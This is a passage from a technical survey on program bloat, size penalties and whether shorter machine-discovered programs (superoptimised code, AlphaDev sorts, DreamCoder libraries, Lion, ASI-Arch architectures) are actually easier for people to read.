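The formula constrains any explanation of bloat in a system of this kind, but it does not explain why longer programs are fitter. In the protection explanation, for instance, padded parents have more children that still work, so long programs tend to be fitter in the next generation. In the crossover bias explanation, the covariance is positive because the tiny programs fail.

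### What a size penalty costs

Parsimony pressure is the genetic-programming term for simplicity pressure. Its usual form subtracts an amount proportional to size from the fitness. The search then selects on $f - c\,\ell$, where the constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this score in place of $f$, the expected change in size becomes:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{\bar f - c\,\bar\ell}$$

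$\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ is the variance of the sizes, a measure of how widely they are spread. The change is zero when

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

In *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, Poli and McPhee (2008) proposed recalculating $c$ this way every generation. For the four programs, the variance is 31.25, so $c$ is 8.75/31.25, or 0.28. The table shows the effect on each program's chance of becoming a parent.

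| Size | Fitness | Chance without penalty | Fitness minus 0.28 × size | Chance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.6 | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 18.75% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 15 | 5 | 31.25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 20 | 6 | 37.5% | 0.4 | 20% |

The penalty brings the expected size of a parent to exactly 12.5, but it also makes the best program, with a fitness of 6, less likely to reproduce than the worst. Without the penalty, the parents would have an average fitness of 4.625, against 4 for the whole population. With it, their average is 4.1, so most of the benefit of selection is lost. The loss is severe in this example because size accounts for 98% of the variation in fitness among the four programs, and the penalty cancels that part. The same method loses less of the benefit when size and fitness are less closely related.

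A badly chosen constant can do more damage. In the same population, a $c$ of 0.2 still lets the average size rise by 1.67, while a $c$ of 0.3 cuts it by 2.5. The right value depends on the problem and changes during the run. If the penalty is too weak, programs bloat anyway, and if it is far too strong, the population collapses into tiny, useless programs.

Poli and McPhee's method avoids this guesswork. It let them control average program size tightly and even make it follow a target that changed during the run. On one problem, the target rose and fell between 100 and 200 nodes over 500 generations. This control is useful if an overseer can read programs only up to a certain length, although it doesn't guarantee that a program of that length will be good.

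In Nordin and Banzhaf's experiment, a moderate, constant penalty removed all the introns after some generations, but the population never reached an optimal solution. They suggested varying the penalty, for example by increasing it towards the end of the run, when the search has already found most of what is needed for a good solution.

Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, report that parsimony pressure, a penalty on program size, lowers average performance in many cases. Some populations fail, and averaging in their poor results obscures the results of others that use the penalty successfully. They also showed that the relationship between program size and performance can be used to measure the penalty's effect. A team that can do several runs might therefore accept some failures and keep a small, good program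 from a successful run, though the risk is larger for a team that can do only one.

### Limits and other controls

The simplest way to control bloat is to limit the size or depth of a tree. Many systems discard a child that exceeds the limit and copy a parent into the next generation instead. Parents close to the limit produce more oversized children, so the system copies them unchanged more often and the population fills up with programs that only just fit. Giving an oversized child a fitness of zero avoids this problem. Depth limits tend to produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the limit, while size limits tend to produce long, stringy ones.

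Other methods act on crossover and mutation. Size-fair crossover limits the size of the replacement subtree based on the size of the one it removes. Hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a smaller piece of itself, so the program always shrinks. Poli's Tarpeian method instead gives a fitness of zero to some randomly chosen programs of above-average size, which also saves the time needed to run them.

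Luke and Panait (2006), in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, combined a depth limit with each of nine other methods and tested the combinations on four problems. A depth limit and a size penalty generally worked better together than alone. The best method varied by problem, but the plain linear penalty, $f - c\,\ell$, did well most consistently. This surprised them because the need to choose $c$ had seemed a serious weakness. They compared tree size and fitness, so their results can guide someone who wants smaller programs with little loss of fitness, but don't rank the methods by how understandable the programs are.

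### Removing dead code from a finished program

An engineer can also let the programs grow and simplify the best one afterwards. This doesn't reduce the run's computing time, but it need not lower fitness. In the nine-node tree, anything multiplied by zero is zero, and adding zero changes nothing, so these two rules of algebra reduce the program to `x * x`. Because the rules hold for every number, the shorter program matches the original even on untested inputs.

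Algebra finds only the patterns that someone has written a rule for. If the language has loops, no procedure can identify all the code that will never matter. Tests can find more of it, but they are less safe. Nordin and Banzhaf's method, which replaces one instruction at a time, misses instructions that cancel out, such as adding 1 to a value and then subtracting 1. They found that such pairs were a small proportion of the code in the first generations and soon gave way to introns that the method could detect.

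The method can also err in the other direction. If a program calculates the same value twice and stores it in the same place, each instruction looks unnecessary while the other is there, but deleting both breaks the program. Removing one, leaving it out, and retesting the rest is safer, as Thompson did with his clamps. Even then, tests cannot distinguish a local intron from a global one, so the engineer needs more varied inputs than the search used, or a proof.

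Researchers often give interpretability as a reason for fighting bloat, but the experiments in this area measure nodes, bits, running time and fitness, not how well people understand the cleaned-up program. Few studies, if any, have tested people's understanding of an evolved program with and without its introns. The comprehension test of Muggleton and colleagues would suit this purpose, with a separate group of people for each version. Removing introns seems very likely to help, because a reader with limited time would no longer have to work out that most of the code is irrelevant. Shortening the working code is less certain to help, because short programs can be hard to read.

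### Language models and bloat

In some recent systems, a language model replaces crossover and mutation, writing each new version from one or more earlier programs. Random cuts no longer damage the code, so protection and removal bias do not apply in their original forms, but the programs can still grow.

van Stein and Kotthoff (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, tracked the code that language models produced for three classes of benchmark problem. With repeated prompting, the models tended to write more complex code, and in some cases the extra complexity made the resulting algorithm perform worse. Different models also had different coding styles. Complexity is not the same as length, but this result is close to the original observation about bloat, in that the code becomes more elaborate without a reliable improvement in its score.

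*LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) tested bloat control in a system where a language model evolves the rule that a second evolutionary search uses to choose parents. The second search looks for formulas that fit a set of data. Without bloat control, the rules' code grew excessively throughout the run, especially when the model's instructions also lacked specialist knowledge of the problem. With bloat control, the model wrote rules of about 50 lines, scores improved faster, and the system generated fewer tokens.

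Simplicity pressure did not lower the score here, though it often does in genetic programming. This may be because much of the extra length added nothing to the score and came from the tendency of language models to write unnecessarily long code, which *LLM-Meta-SR* mentions.

If a language model does lengthen programs by habit, the calculation of average size needs another term. Crossover adds as much as it removes on average, but a model's edits may not. The expected change in size is then

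$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar f} + \bar g$$

where $\bar g$ is the average number of lines that an edit adds to a selected parent. Poli and McPhee's penalty cancels only the first term. If each edit adds three lines on average, the programs will still grow by three lines per generation, even when selection does not favour length at all. To stop this, the designer has to make the penalty stronger or get the model to write shorter code.

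*LLM-Meta-SR* also concludes that bloat control makes the evolved code more interpretable, based on measurements of code length, token counts and scores. Fifty lines are certainly quicker to read than several hundred, but the paper, like the older work on genetic programming, uses shorter code as a proxy for code that people understand better.

Another possibility is to stop the search earlier. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined complete records of runs in which language models proposed the changes. Most of each run's budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program, which had a short line of descent from the starting program. The abandoned branches are not in the final code, so they are wasted search rather than bloat. On mathematical problems, however, the study also took one program from partway through a run and tuned its adjustable numbers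 with a standard statistical method. The tuned program often matched or beat the run's final result.

This suggests that, on such problems, much of the later evolution only adjusts numbers within a structure the search has already found. A developer could stop the evolution once the structure is in place and tune the numbers separately. If the code tends to become more complex with each round of rewriting, as van Stein and Kotthoff observed, the intermediate program may be easier to read than the final one. Someone would have to compare the two to find out.

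## Program synthesis and the difference between short and readable

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from a specification or from examples of what it should do. When examples define the task, many programs usually fit. If the inputs 1, 2 and 3 should give 1, 4 and 9, then `x * x` fits, but so does a table that lists only those three answers. *LILO* (Grand, Wong et al., 2023) explains that the usual way to choose among them is to prefer the program with the shortest description. A short program can't list every case, so it is more likely to contain a rule that also works on new inputs.

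Superoptimisers shorten a single program as far as possible, while library learning shortens a whole collection of programs by giving them shared functions. Because both make code shorter, they are a good test of whether simplicity pressure also makes code easier to understand.

### A sign function in four instructions

A superoptimiser searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of processor instructions that does a given job. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes one for Motorola's 68020 processor. It takes an ordinary machine-language program as its specification, then tries every sequence of one instruction from a chosen set, then of two, then of three, and so on, until it finds one that computes the same function as the program.

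Massalin's first version checked each candidate exactly, tested about 40 per second and could not get beyond programs of three instructions. A later version instead ran each candidate on a few test inputs, which let it test 50,000 per second and find programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours. Almost every wrong candidate failed immediately, and Massalin inspected the ones that passed by hand.

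One of the test cases was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A compiler turned the obvious program into nine instructions. By Massalin's estimate, most programmers would need eight and clever ones six. The superoptimiser found four:

```
add.l   d0, d0      d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l  d1, d1      d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l  d0          d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
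addx.l  d1, d1      d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The number starts in `d0` and the answer ends up in `d1`. Both are registers, slots in the processor that hold 32 binary digits. The carry is one extra digit. Each of these instructions sets it to 1 if an addition overflows the register or a subtraction has to borrow, and to 0 otherwise. The processor stores −5 as 2³² − 5, so the top digit of every negative number is 1, and doubling the number pushes that digit into the carry. This is what happens to 5, 0 and −5:

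| After | Start with 5 | Start with 0 | Start with −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| `subx` | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| `negx` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 |
| `addx` | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

The second instruction subtracts `d1` from itself, so the register's previous value doesn't matter. The third is there only for its effect on the carry, and the program never uses the value it leaves in `d0`.

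Massalin's explanation of these four instructions takes more than a hundred words, and it names the wrong register in the case of zero. It also needs care when the input is −2,147,483,648, the most negative number that fits in the register, because doubling it leaves exactly 0 in `d0`. The carry is still 1 from the second instruction, so the third has to borrow, and the answer is correctly −1. A reader who has learned that the third instruction sets the carry whenever `d0` is not zero would instead expect a carry of 0 and an answer of −2. Massalin's test inputs were −1000, 0, 456 and then every number from −1024 to 1024, so they did not include this case.

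The explanation is longer than the program because the program leaves out most of what a reader needs: how the processor stores negative numbers, what each instruction does to the carry, and what the registers represent between steps. The obvious version, which begins with "if x is greater than 0, return 1", relies on ideas that every programmer already has. Adding an instruction to make a hidden step explicit would mean the program was no longer the shortest. Comments would not count towards its length, but the search does not produce any.

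Readers have less difficulty once they learn to recognise groups of instructions as units. Massalin noticed that the first two instructions also appear together in the superoptimiser's shortest absolute-value program without conditional jumps, where they again extract the sign of a number. A reader who knows that pair as one idiom has only two more instructions to work out. On Intel's 8086 processor, a single instruction extracts the sign, and the whole function takes three instructions.

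Massalin found the superoptimiser most useful for small sections of code inside a program whose overall flow stayed conventional and maintainable. Another way to limit the loss of readability is to leave such sequences to the compiler. Granlund and Kenner (1992) adopted Massalin's technique for this in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*. If a compiler inserts the four instructions, programmers can keep reading and editing the ordinary version.

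### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Sorting a long list usually involves sorting many tiny ones, so libraries contain special routines for three, four or five numbers. In Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, a DeepMind system called AlphaDev wrote such routines one instruction at a time, as if making moves in a game. It earned rewards for correct output and for short or fast code, and a neural network learned from earlier games which moves to try. Its routine for three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. Its routine for five had 42, compared with 46, and its routine for four matched the human version at 28.

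Routines this small can be checked completely. Three numbers can come in only 13 orders, counting ties, and AlphaDev tested its candidates on all possible orders. The number of orders rises quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 47,293 for seven. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give a proof that lists of only 0s and 1s are enough to test a fixed-length sort of this type, which reduces the work to 64 lists for six numbers and 128 for seven. Ullrich and Hack (2024) argue in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that the standard theorem behind this shortcut does not cover programs in which comparing and moving are separate instructions. They instead test every ordering of distinct numbers, which means at most 120 orderings for three to five numbers.

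These tests can show that a routine works without showing why, but the explanation of the missing instruction turned out to be short. The human version sorts three numbers, A, B and C, in three steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The first step deals with B and C, and the other two bring in A. Together, those last two steps find the smallest of the three numbers. But B is already no larger than C by then, so the smaller of A and B must be the smallest of the three, and one instruction is unnecessary. Mankowitz and colleagues named this the "swap move".

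Without that fact about B and C, the code is confusing even to specialists. Justine, an experienced programmer who maintains a C library, turned the published instructions into a working program in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023). Given 3, 1, 2, it returned 2, 1, 3. The program has only 13 instructions before it returns, but Justine still misidentified the cause of the error. Based on a comment in the C++ version, Justine concluded that the published code was only part of a sorting routine and assumed that the second and third numbers were already in order. That is true of the C++ code, but it does not explain the wrong answer, because 1 and 2 were in order. Working through Justine's program by hand shows that it needs those two numbers in descending order, and it correctly sorts 3, 2, 1. A comparison must have changed direction somewhere between AlphaDev's original and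 this translation.

The C++ version is much easier to follow. DeepMind's engineers reverse-engineered AlphaDev's instructions into C++ for libc++, the LLVM compiler project's standard library. The function is called `__partially_sorted_swap`, and the comment above it states the assumption about the inputs. According to LLVM's patch description, reinforcement learning generated the new routines. The function was still in LLVM's source code in January 2025. To sort five numbers, the engineers chose a 43-instruction routine over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++.

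The new library code was up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. Some of that gain came from the swap move and some from avoiding branches, the points where a program jumps to one instruction or another depending on a condition. Length was an excellent guide to speed in branch-free routines, but not a reliable one in routines that had to branch. Among the branching routines, the correlation between length and running time was 0.65 for those that sort up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, so longer programs tended to be faster in the last group.

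Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a proof by exhaustive search that no program for sorting three numbers could have fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents one with 14 and another with 15. The first repeats some instructions in a loop. The second looks up where each number belongs in a table of 24 entries, which does not count towards its length because it is data. Ullrich and Hack's search confirms the minimum of 17 if the program may only move values, compare them and move them conditionally. Whether a program is the shortest possible therefore depends on which instructions are allowed and what counts as part of the program.

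Neri also wrote a plain C version in which each line does one simple thing. This readable version compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, but it ran faster. AlphaDev's routine took between 6% and 29% longer, depending on the compiler and processor.

### A library that shortens many programs

The DreamCoder system (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) also favors short programs, but it can define new functions for them to use. It starts with a few basic functions and a set of small tasks, each defined by a handful of examples. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, then adds patterns that the solutions share to its library as new functions. It also trains a neural network to guide the next search, and the cycle repeats.

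When DreamCoder chooses a library $L$, it tries to make this total as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{DL}(L) \;+\; \sum_{x} \mathrm{DL}(\rho_x \mid L)$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the shortest available rewriting of the program that solves task $x$, using the functions in $L$. DL stands for description length, which is the negative logarithm of a probability. With base-2 logarithms, it is the number of bits needed to write something down in a code that gives shorter entries to likelier things. Choosing one function from a library of 16 equally likely functions takes 4 bits, and choosing from 32 takes 5. Adding a function therefore requires bits for its own definition and slightly increases the bits needed for every other choice. The new function has to shorten the programs enough to make up for both.

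Counting symbols gives a simpler version of the same calculation. Take three programs that keep a result between 0 and 100:

```
max(0, min(100, a + b))
max(0, min(100, a - b))
max(0, min(100, a * 2))
```

Leaving out brackets and commas, each of the three programs has seven symbols, for a total of 21. Defining `clamp(x)` as `max(0, min(100, x))` takes six symbols, one for the name and five for the body. The programs become `clamp(a + b)`, `clamp(a - b)` and `clamp(a * 2)`, with four symbols each, which brings the total to 18. With only two of the programs, the total would be 14 with or without `clamp`, so the function starts to save space with its third use.

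Moving a pattern shared by three programs into one function makes the code shorter. It probably also helps the reader, who has to work out the pattern only once and can change the limit in one place. But the total size would be just as small if the function were called `f7`, or if the three programs were unrelated. If one program's 100 is a percentage and another's is the boiling point of water, merging them still shortens the code, but the next person to change the limit for one program will break the other.

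DreamCoder's best-known example is a program that sorts a list. The system worked through 109 list-processing tasks and built a library of around 20 functions. One of them finds the nth largest number in a list, and is built from other learned functions, including one that finds the maximum. With this library, the sorting program takes five function calls. It finds the largest number, the second largest and so on, and puts them in order. Written in the basic functions that DreamCoder started with, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues call that version "long and cryptic".

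Here the shorter program is clearly easier to read, whereas with the sign function the shorter program was harder to read. This program is easier because its five calls correspond to ideas that people already have. But a reader still has to find out that a particular library function means "nth largest", and that function is four layers of definitions deep. Grand and colleagues point out that DreamCoder's libraries are not always interpretable, since reading them takes knowledge of both the subject and lambda calculus, the mathematical notation DreamCoder uses for its programs.

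### Names written by a language model

LILO, a program synthesis system, names the functions it learns. A language model writes programs for the tasks, and a compression tool called Stitch turns the patterns they share into functions labelled with numbers. In a set of text-editing tasks, `fn_42` was a nested expression that matches a, e, i, o or u. A second language model then writes a name and description for each function based on how programs use it. It named this one `vowel_regex`, and later functions could refer to a consonant as anything that `vowel_regex` does not match.

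Grand and colleagues added the names after finding that a library of numbered functions surprisingly made the first language model worse at solving new tasks. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks the model solved over three runs.

| Type of task | No library | Library with numbered functions | Library with names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1 | 53.2 | 62.9 |
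| Answering questions about scenes | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Drawing | 32.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Compression shortened the example programs the model learned from, but Grand and colleagues suspected it also worked like deliberate obfuscation. Adding names recovered less than half of the loss in text editing, most of the small loss on scenes and none of the loss in drawing, where results varied widely from run to run. The library was more useful when LILO also ran a systematic search through possible programs. LILO had the best average in all three areas when it used both the search and the names.

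The reader in this experiment was a language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. But it agrees with what Muggleton and colleagues found when they gave people logical rules with anonymous names like `p1`.

Some of LILO's descriptions were wrong. Two functions that draw polygons received names about moving and rotating in a loop, which describe how they work but not what they draw. One is also described as having sides that double in length, although they stay the same. The language model documents the functions one after another and sometimes repeats a statement that was true of an earlier function but not of the current one. An overseer who trusted that description would expect the wrong picture, and checking it requires reading the code, which the description was supposed to make unnecessary.

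### What a count of symbols leaves out

A program's size is the number of symbols, instructions or bits it contains. How hard it is to read depends less on its size than on whether the reader knows the concepts it uses, whether its names point to those concepts, and whether it contains some redundancy.

Redundant code or text repeats what a careful reader could in principle work out. The comment on `__partially_sorted_swap` is redundant because someone could deduce the assumption from the instructions. A programmer might also add the line `assert b <= c`, which stops the program if the assumption is false. This line never changes the output as long as the rest of the code is right, so Nordin and Banzhaf's test for introns would mark it for deletion. Any simplicity pressure strong enough to remove everything that doesn't affect the score would also remove it. But it may be the most useful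 line in the routine for a person who has to change the code later.

Making a program as short as possible can make it hard to read. In Perl golf, players compete to write the shortest program for a task in the language Perl. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* that the results are famously incomprehensible.

### Measuring simplicity by what readers know

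A defender of simplicity pressure could accept all this and argue that these systems measure size the wrong way. A program's length always depends on the language it is written in. The sign function takes four instructions on one processor and three on another, and DreamCoder's sorting program takes 32 calls in one language and five in another. If the language consisted of concepts its readers already had, the shortest program would require them to learn the least.

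Nobody has a list of those concepts, but a language model that has learned from a great deal of human code may be a rough substitute. Kovačič and colleagues built a system called Librarian on this idea. It takes several programs, has a language model propose up to eight ways to rewrite them around a shared library, discards any proposal that passes fewer tests than the original, and keeps the one with the lowest value of

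$$-\log p(L) \;-\; \sum_n \log p(\rho_n \mid L)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a second language model assigns to the text of the library $L$, and then to each rewritten program $\rho_n$ after it has read the library. The form is the same as DreamCoder's, but a long passage of ordinary code can now cost less than a short passage of strange code.

The two leap-year functions show how the ranking could change. The three constants in `leap_fast` have 26 decimal digits between them. If a model cannot predict those digits at all, each one takes about 3.3 bits to encode, or about 86 bits in total. The calendar rule in `leap_plain` appears in many textbooks, so a model could predict most of it and encode it in few bits. The longer function would then probably count as the simpler one.

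On solutions to programming-contest problems, Librarian reduced the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) to 66% of the original and the description length to 53%. The share of tests passed rose by about six percentage points, to 91%. Choosing rewrites by description length also reduced the token count and the number of possible paths through the code, but choosing by either of those did not reduce description length as much. However, 38% of the library functions were used only once, so they were not really shared. When coding agents from early 2025 tried to combine several whole code repositories into one library, description length rose in every case that Kovačič and colleagues list, to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original.

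The evidence that people agree with this measure is thin. Four judges compared pairs of rewrites for 19 problems. Description length matched their preferences best, with token count a reasonable second. The judges did not know the scores, but all four had co-written the paper. They were told to give most weight to whether the functions were reusable, and that short main programs were not automatically better. Readability was one of several other criteria. The study therefore measured which library these judges preferred, and nobody had to explain a program, predict its output or change it.

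A language model's familiarity with code can also differ from a person's. If Hüffner's article appeared often enough in the training data, a model could predict his constants easily, and `leap_fast` would count as simple by this measure without being clearer to people. The problem could grow as models learn from more code written by other models, because habits common in that code would count as simple whether or not human readers share them.

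Psychologists have also studied which abstractions people form for themselves. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study, DreamCoder's style of library learning only partly accounted for the patterns people reused. Matching their behaviour also required other biases, such as a preference for saving physical effort. The 2026 work compares people with compression-based models on a changing series of tasks, where they must decide what to turn into a reusable unit before they know what comes next. Programmers face the same problem when they design a library, because the functions that best compress their existing programs may not be the ones they will want for the next program.

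## Learning algorithms and architectures discovered by search

A search can also produce an optimiser, an architecture or an entire learning algorithm for another machine. A flaw in any of these may affect every network later trained with it. Researchers have searched over programs, formulas and neural networks, and which of these they choose largely determines what people can find out about the result.

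### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete learning algorithms from basic mathematics. Each candidate was a program with three functions. `Setup` prepared a small memory, `Predict` gave an answer for one example, and `Learn` adjusted the memory after the program was given the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations that the researchers considered high-school mathematics, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector, but no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning. The search began with empty programs and scored candidates on how well they distinguished two kinds of object in tiny images.

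The best algorithm reached 84.06% accuracy on new images. A hand-designed two-layer neural network, tuned with the same amount of computing, reached 82.22%.

The raw code of that algorithm had 26 instructions. An automatic analysis worked out which ones could affect the prediction and deleted the other nine. These three lines appear in the raw code in this order, with other instructions between them:

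```
s6 = cos(s4)
s4 = s4 + s6
s4 = std(m0)
```

The first two lines have no effect, even though the second uses the first's result, because the third overwrites `s4` before anything reads it. Deleting them is safe for any data, which isn't guaranteed for introns identified only by testing.

The analysis had to keep `s5 = sin(s4)`, where `s4` is the prediction error, because that line changes the result. But Real and colleagues tried the program without it and found no significant loss of accuracy, probably because the error lies between −1 and 1, where a number and its sine are fairly close.

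They then picked out six larger sections of code that looked important. They removed one section at a time, retuned all the program's constants and measured the accuracy again. Two sections made no significant difference, so they deleted them. The other four did the following:

| Section | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|
| Adds up the weights from every training step | 4.11% |
| Multiplies two altered copies of the input together through the weights | 1.46% |
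| Scales every gradient to the same length | 1.20% |
| Adds random noise to the input | 0.16% |

Real and colleagues describe all four losses as large, which overstates the last one. They also inserted the four sections into simpler algorithms and found that the sections improved those too.

The most important part of the code is easy to miss. At the end of `Predict`, the program replaces its current weights with the sum of all its past weights, and `Learn` then restores the current ones. The two functions alternate during training, so the replacement has no effect, but during testing `Learn` never runs and `Predict` keeps using the sum. The algorithm therefore works differently in training and in testing, and a reader can discover this only by knowing the order in which the surrounding software calls the functions. The difference is harmless here and resembles a technique that people already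 used.

Reading the code also exposed a fault in some evolved programs. They calculated their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, as the length of a vector. That length happened to work well on the small images used in the search but poorly on larger ones, where accuracy could drop dramatically. Real and colleagues found these lines by hand and replaced each with a constant they could tune. Removing dead code would not have fixed the fault, because the programs were using these lines.

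Other lines of code were readable but remained unexplained. When the task had ten kinds of object instead of two, 24 out of 30 searches produced programs that based the learning rate on the average of the weights. None of the 30 searches with two kinds did. Real and colleagues say they do not know why.

### Lion, from 21 statements to six

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an evolutionary search for a new optimiser. The search started from AdamW, the standard choice for training large networks, and inserted, deleted and altered statements in the program. The researchers deliberately allowed redundant statements, because each mutation changes only one statement and a useless one may later become part of an improvement. By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements were redundant.

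The program that became Lion had 21 statements. One of them stored the sign of a variable, and the next overwrote it with the variable minus itself, which is always zero. Nothing used either result. An automatic analysis removed eight redundant statements, and applying the learning rate once instead of twice brought the total down to 12. People then reduced the 12 statements to six:

| In the 12-statement program | What people did | Reason |
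|---|---|---|
| `clip` and `arcsin` change the gradient | Deleted both | They saw no drop in quality |
| Three statements square `m`, take the square root and divide `m` by it | Replaced them with `sign` | The result is always 1 or −1 |
| The program stores two running averages, `m` and `v` | Kept one, with a factor of 0.99 | 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 |
| `cosh` changes `m` at the end of each step | Deleted it | The next step overwrites `m` |

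The automatic analysis missed `cosh` because it examined one training step at a time, and the program returns `m` at the end of the step. Chen and colleagues list the need for manual simplification as a limitation of their method.

In the final rule, $w$ is a weight, $g$ is its gradient (how fast the network's error rises as the weight increases) and $m$ is the momentum, a running average of past gradients:

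$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big)$$

$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero.

Suppose that $w = 0.5$, $m = 0.02$, $g = -0.3$, $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 1$. Then $c = 0.018 - 0.03 = -0.012$, and its sign is −1. The new weight is $0.5 - 0.0001 \times (-1 + 0.5) = 0.50005$, and the new momentum is $0.0198 - 0.003 = 0.0168$. The weight goes up because the latest gradient outweighed the momentum. A gradient of −30 would have changed the weight by the same amount in this step, because the weight update uses only the sign of $c$.

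That property lets a reader predict how Lion will behave. Its steps are usually larger than AdamW's, so it needs a smaller learning rate. It also stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two, and in one case this cut the number of chips needed from 16 to eight. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, likewise considers Lion easier to analyse than a large learned network, but warns that a rule found on small tasks needs careful checking on large ones.

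It is less clear why Lion often trains better networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds a kind of noise that stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. One image classifier trained with Lion made more errors on its training data and fewer on new images, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

The manual simplification was also less exact than it looks. The two unrounded factors in the raw program are about 0.9 and 1.109, so each step keeps about 99.8% of the old average, while Lion keeps 99%. As a result, a gradient's influence halves after about 69 steps in Lion but would take about 390 steps to halve in the raw program. The published tests still hold because they used the simplified rule, but people who study Lion are studying a close variant of the program that the search found.

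This readable rule performed at least as well as AdamW in most of the tests. The same classifier scored 77.44% with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW, though the gap narrowed to 0.65 points when the researchers varied the training images more heavily. On a very large collection of text, models trained with Lion predicted the next token no better than those trained with the comparison optimiser. Chen and colleagues report that simplifying the 12-statement program into Lion did not reduce quality, but they don't give scores for the two side by side.

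### Architectures designed by language models

Earlier systems for architecture search mostly chose from options that people had drawn up, whereas a language model can write the code for a new kind of layer. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose a new design and give a reason for it, write and debug the code, and analyse the results to guide the next attempt.

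ASI-Arch searched for linear attention designs. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention keeps a running memory of fixed size instead, so the work only doubles. The system tried 1,773 designs in small networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat an existing design called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion.

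A design's score gave equal weight to its training loss, its benchmark results, and a language model's grade of its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. The grade pushed the search somewhat toward simpler designs, though it reflected a model's idea of elegance rather than a person's. Because the scoring formula limited the credit for large improvements in loss and benchmark results, the grade had relatively more influence later in the run.

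The five large networks scored an average of 0.56 points higher than DeltaNet on 14 benchmarks. The best averaged 52.01%, against 51.04% for DeltaNet, and Xu and colleagues point out that this gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times that of Mamba2, which people designed. Picking the best of five overstates the system's performance, however, and the weakest network gained 0.07 points, less than Mamba2. On the six benchmarks that the search had not used, the average gain was only 0.29 points. The results come without margins of error. The new designs also used 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly.

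The term "state of the art" is also doubtful. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same figures, 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, but describes the designs only as better than DeltaNet. The work's original title was bolder. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the work as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players.

A specialist would recognise most of the parts in these designs. When a language model classified where the ideas came from, it attributed 51.7% to published research and 10.1% to the system's own invention (6.6% among the 105). How the parts fit together is harder to follow. One finalist, PathGateFusionNet, first separates direct copying from the use of context, then divides the context among three branches, and adds a further path and a gate on the output.

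The language model writes a reason for each design, but this explains what its parts are meant to do, not what they actually do. Real and colleagues removed parts in controlled experiments, whereas ASI-Arch estimates each part's contribution by comparing related designs. Some parts of the finalists may therefore do nothing useful.

A later search produced a design that is easier to explain, because a reader who knows the design it builds on has only one change to learn. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) evaluated 63 candidates and selected one, Context-First DeltaNet. It adds a second memory, a vector, to an existing design that stores its memory in a matrix. The vector contributes the same information to every query. The two memories together predict a value for each new token. The network corrects the vector first, then corrects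 the matrix for the remaining error. The paper reports that the new design had better results than three existing designs and remained effective at 1.3 billion parameters.

### A learning rule that is a neural network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and an update rule determines how each experience changes the agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) showed that a search could discover an entire rule, including what the agent should learn to predict. In *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues summarise a much larger effort at Google DeepMind, which they published in *Nature*. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network.

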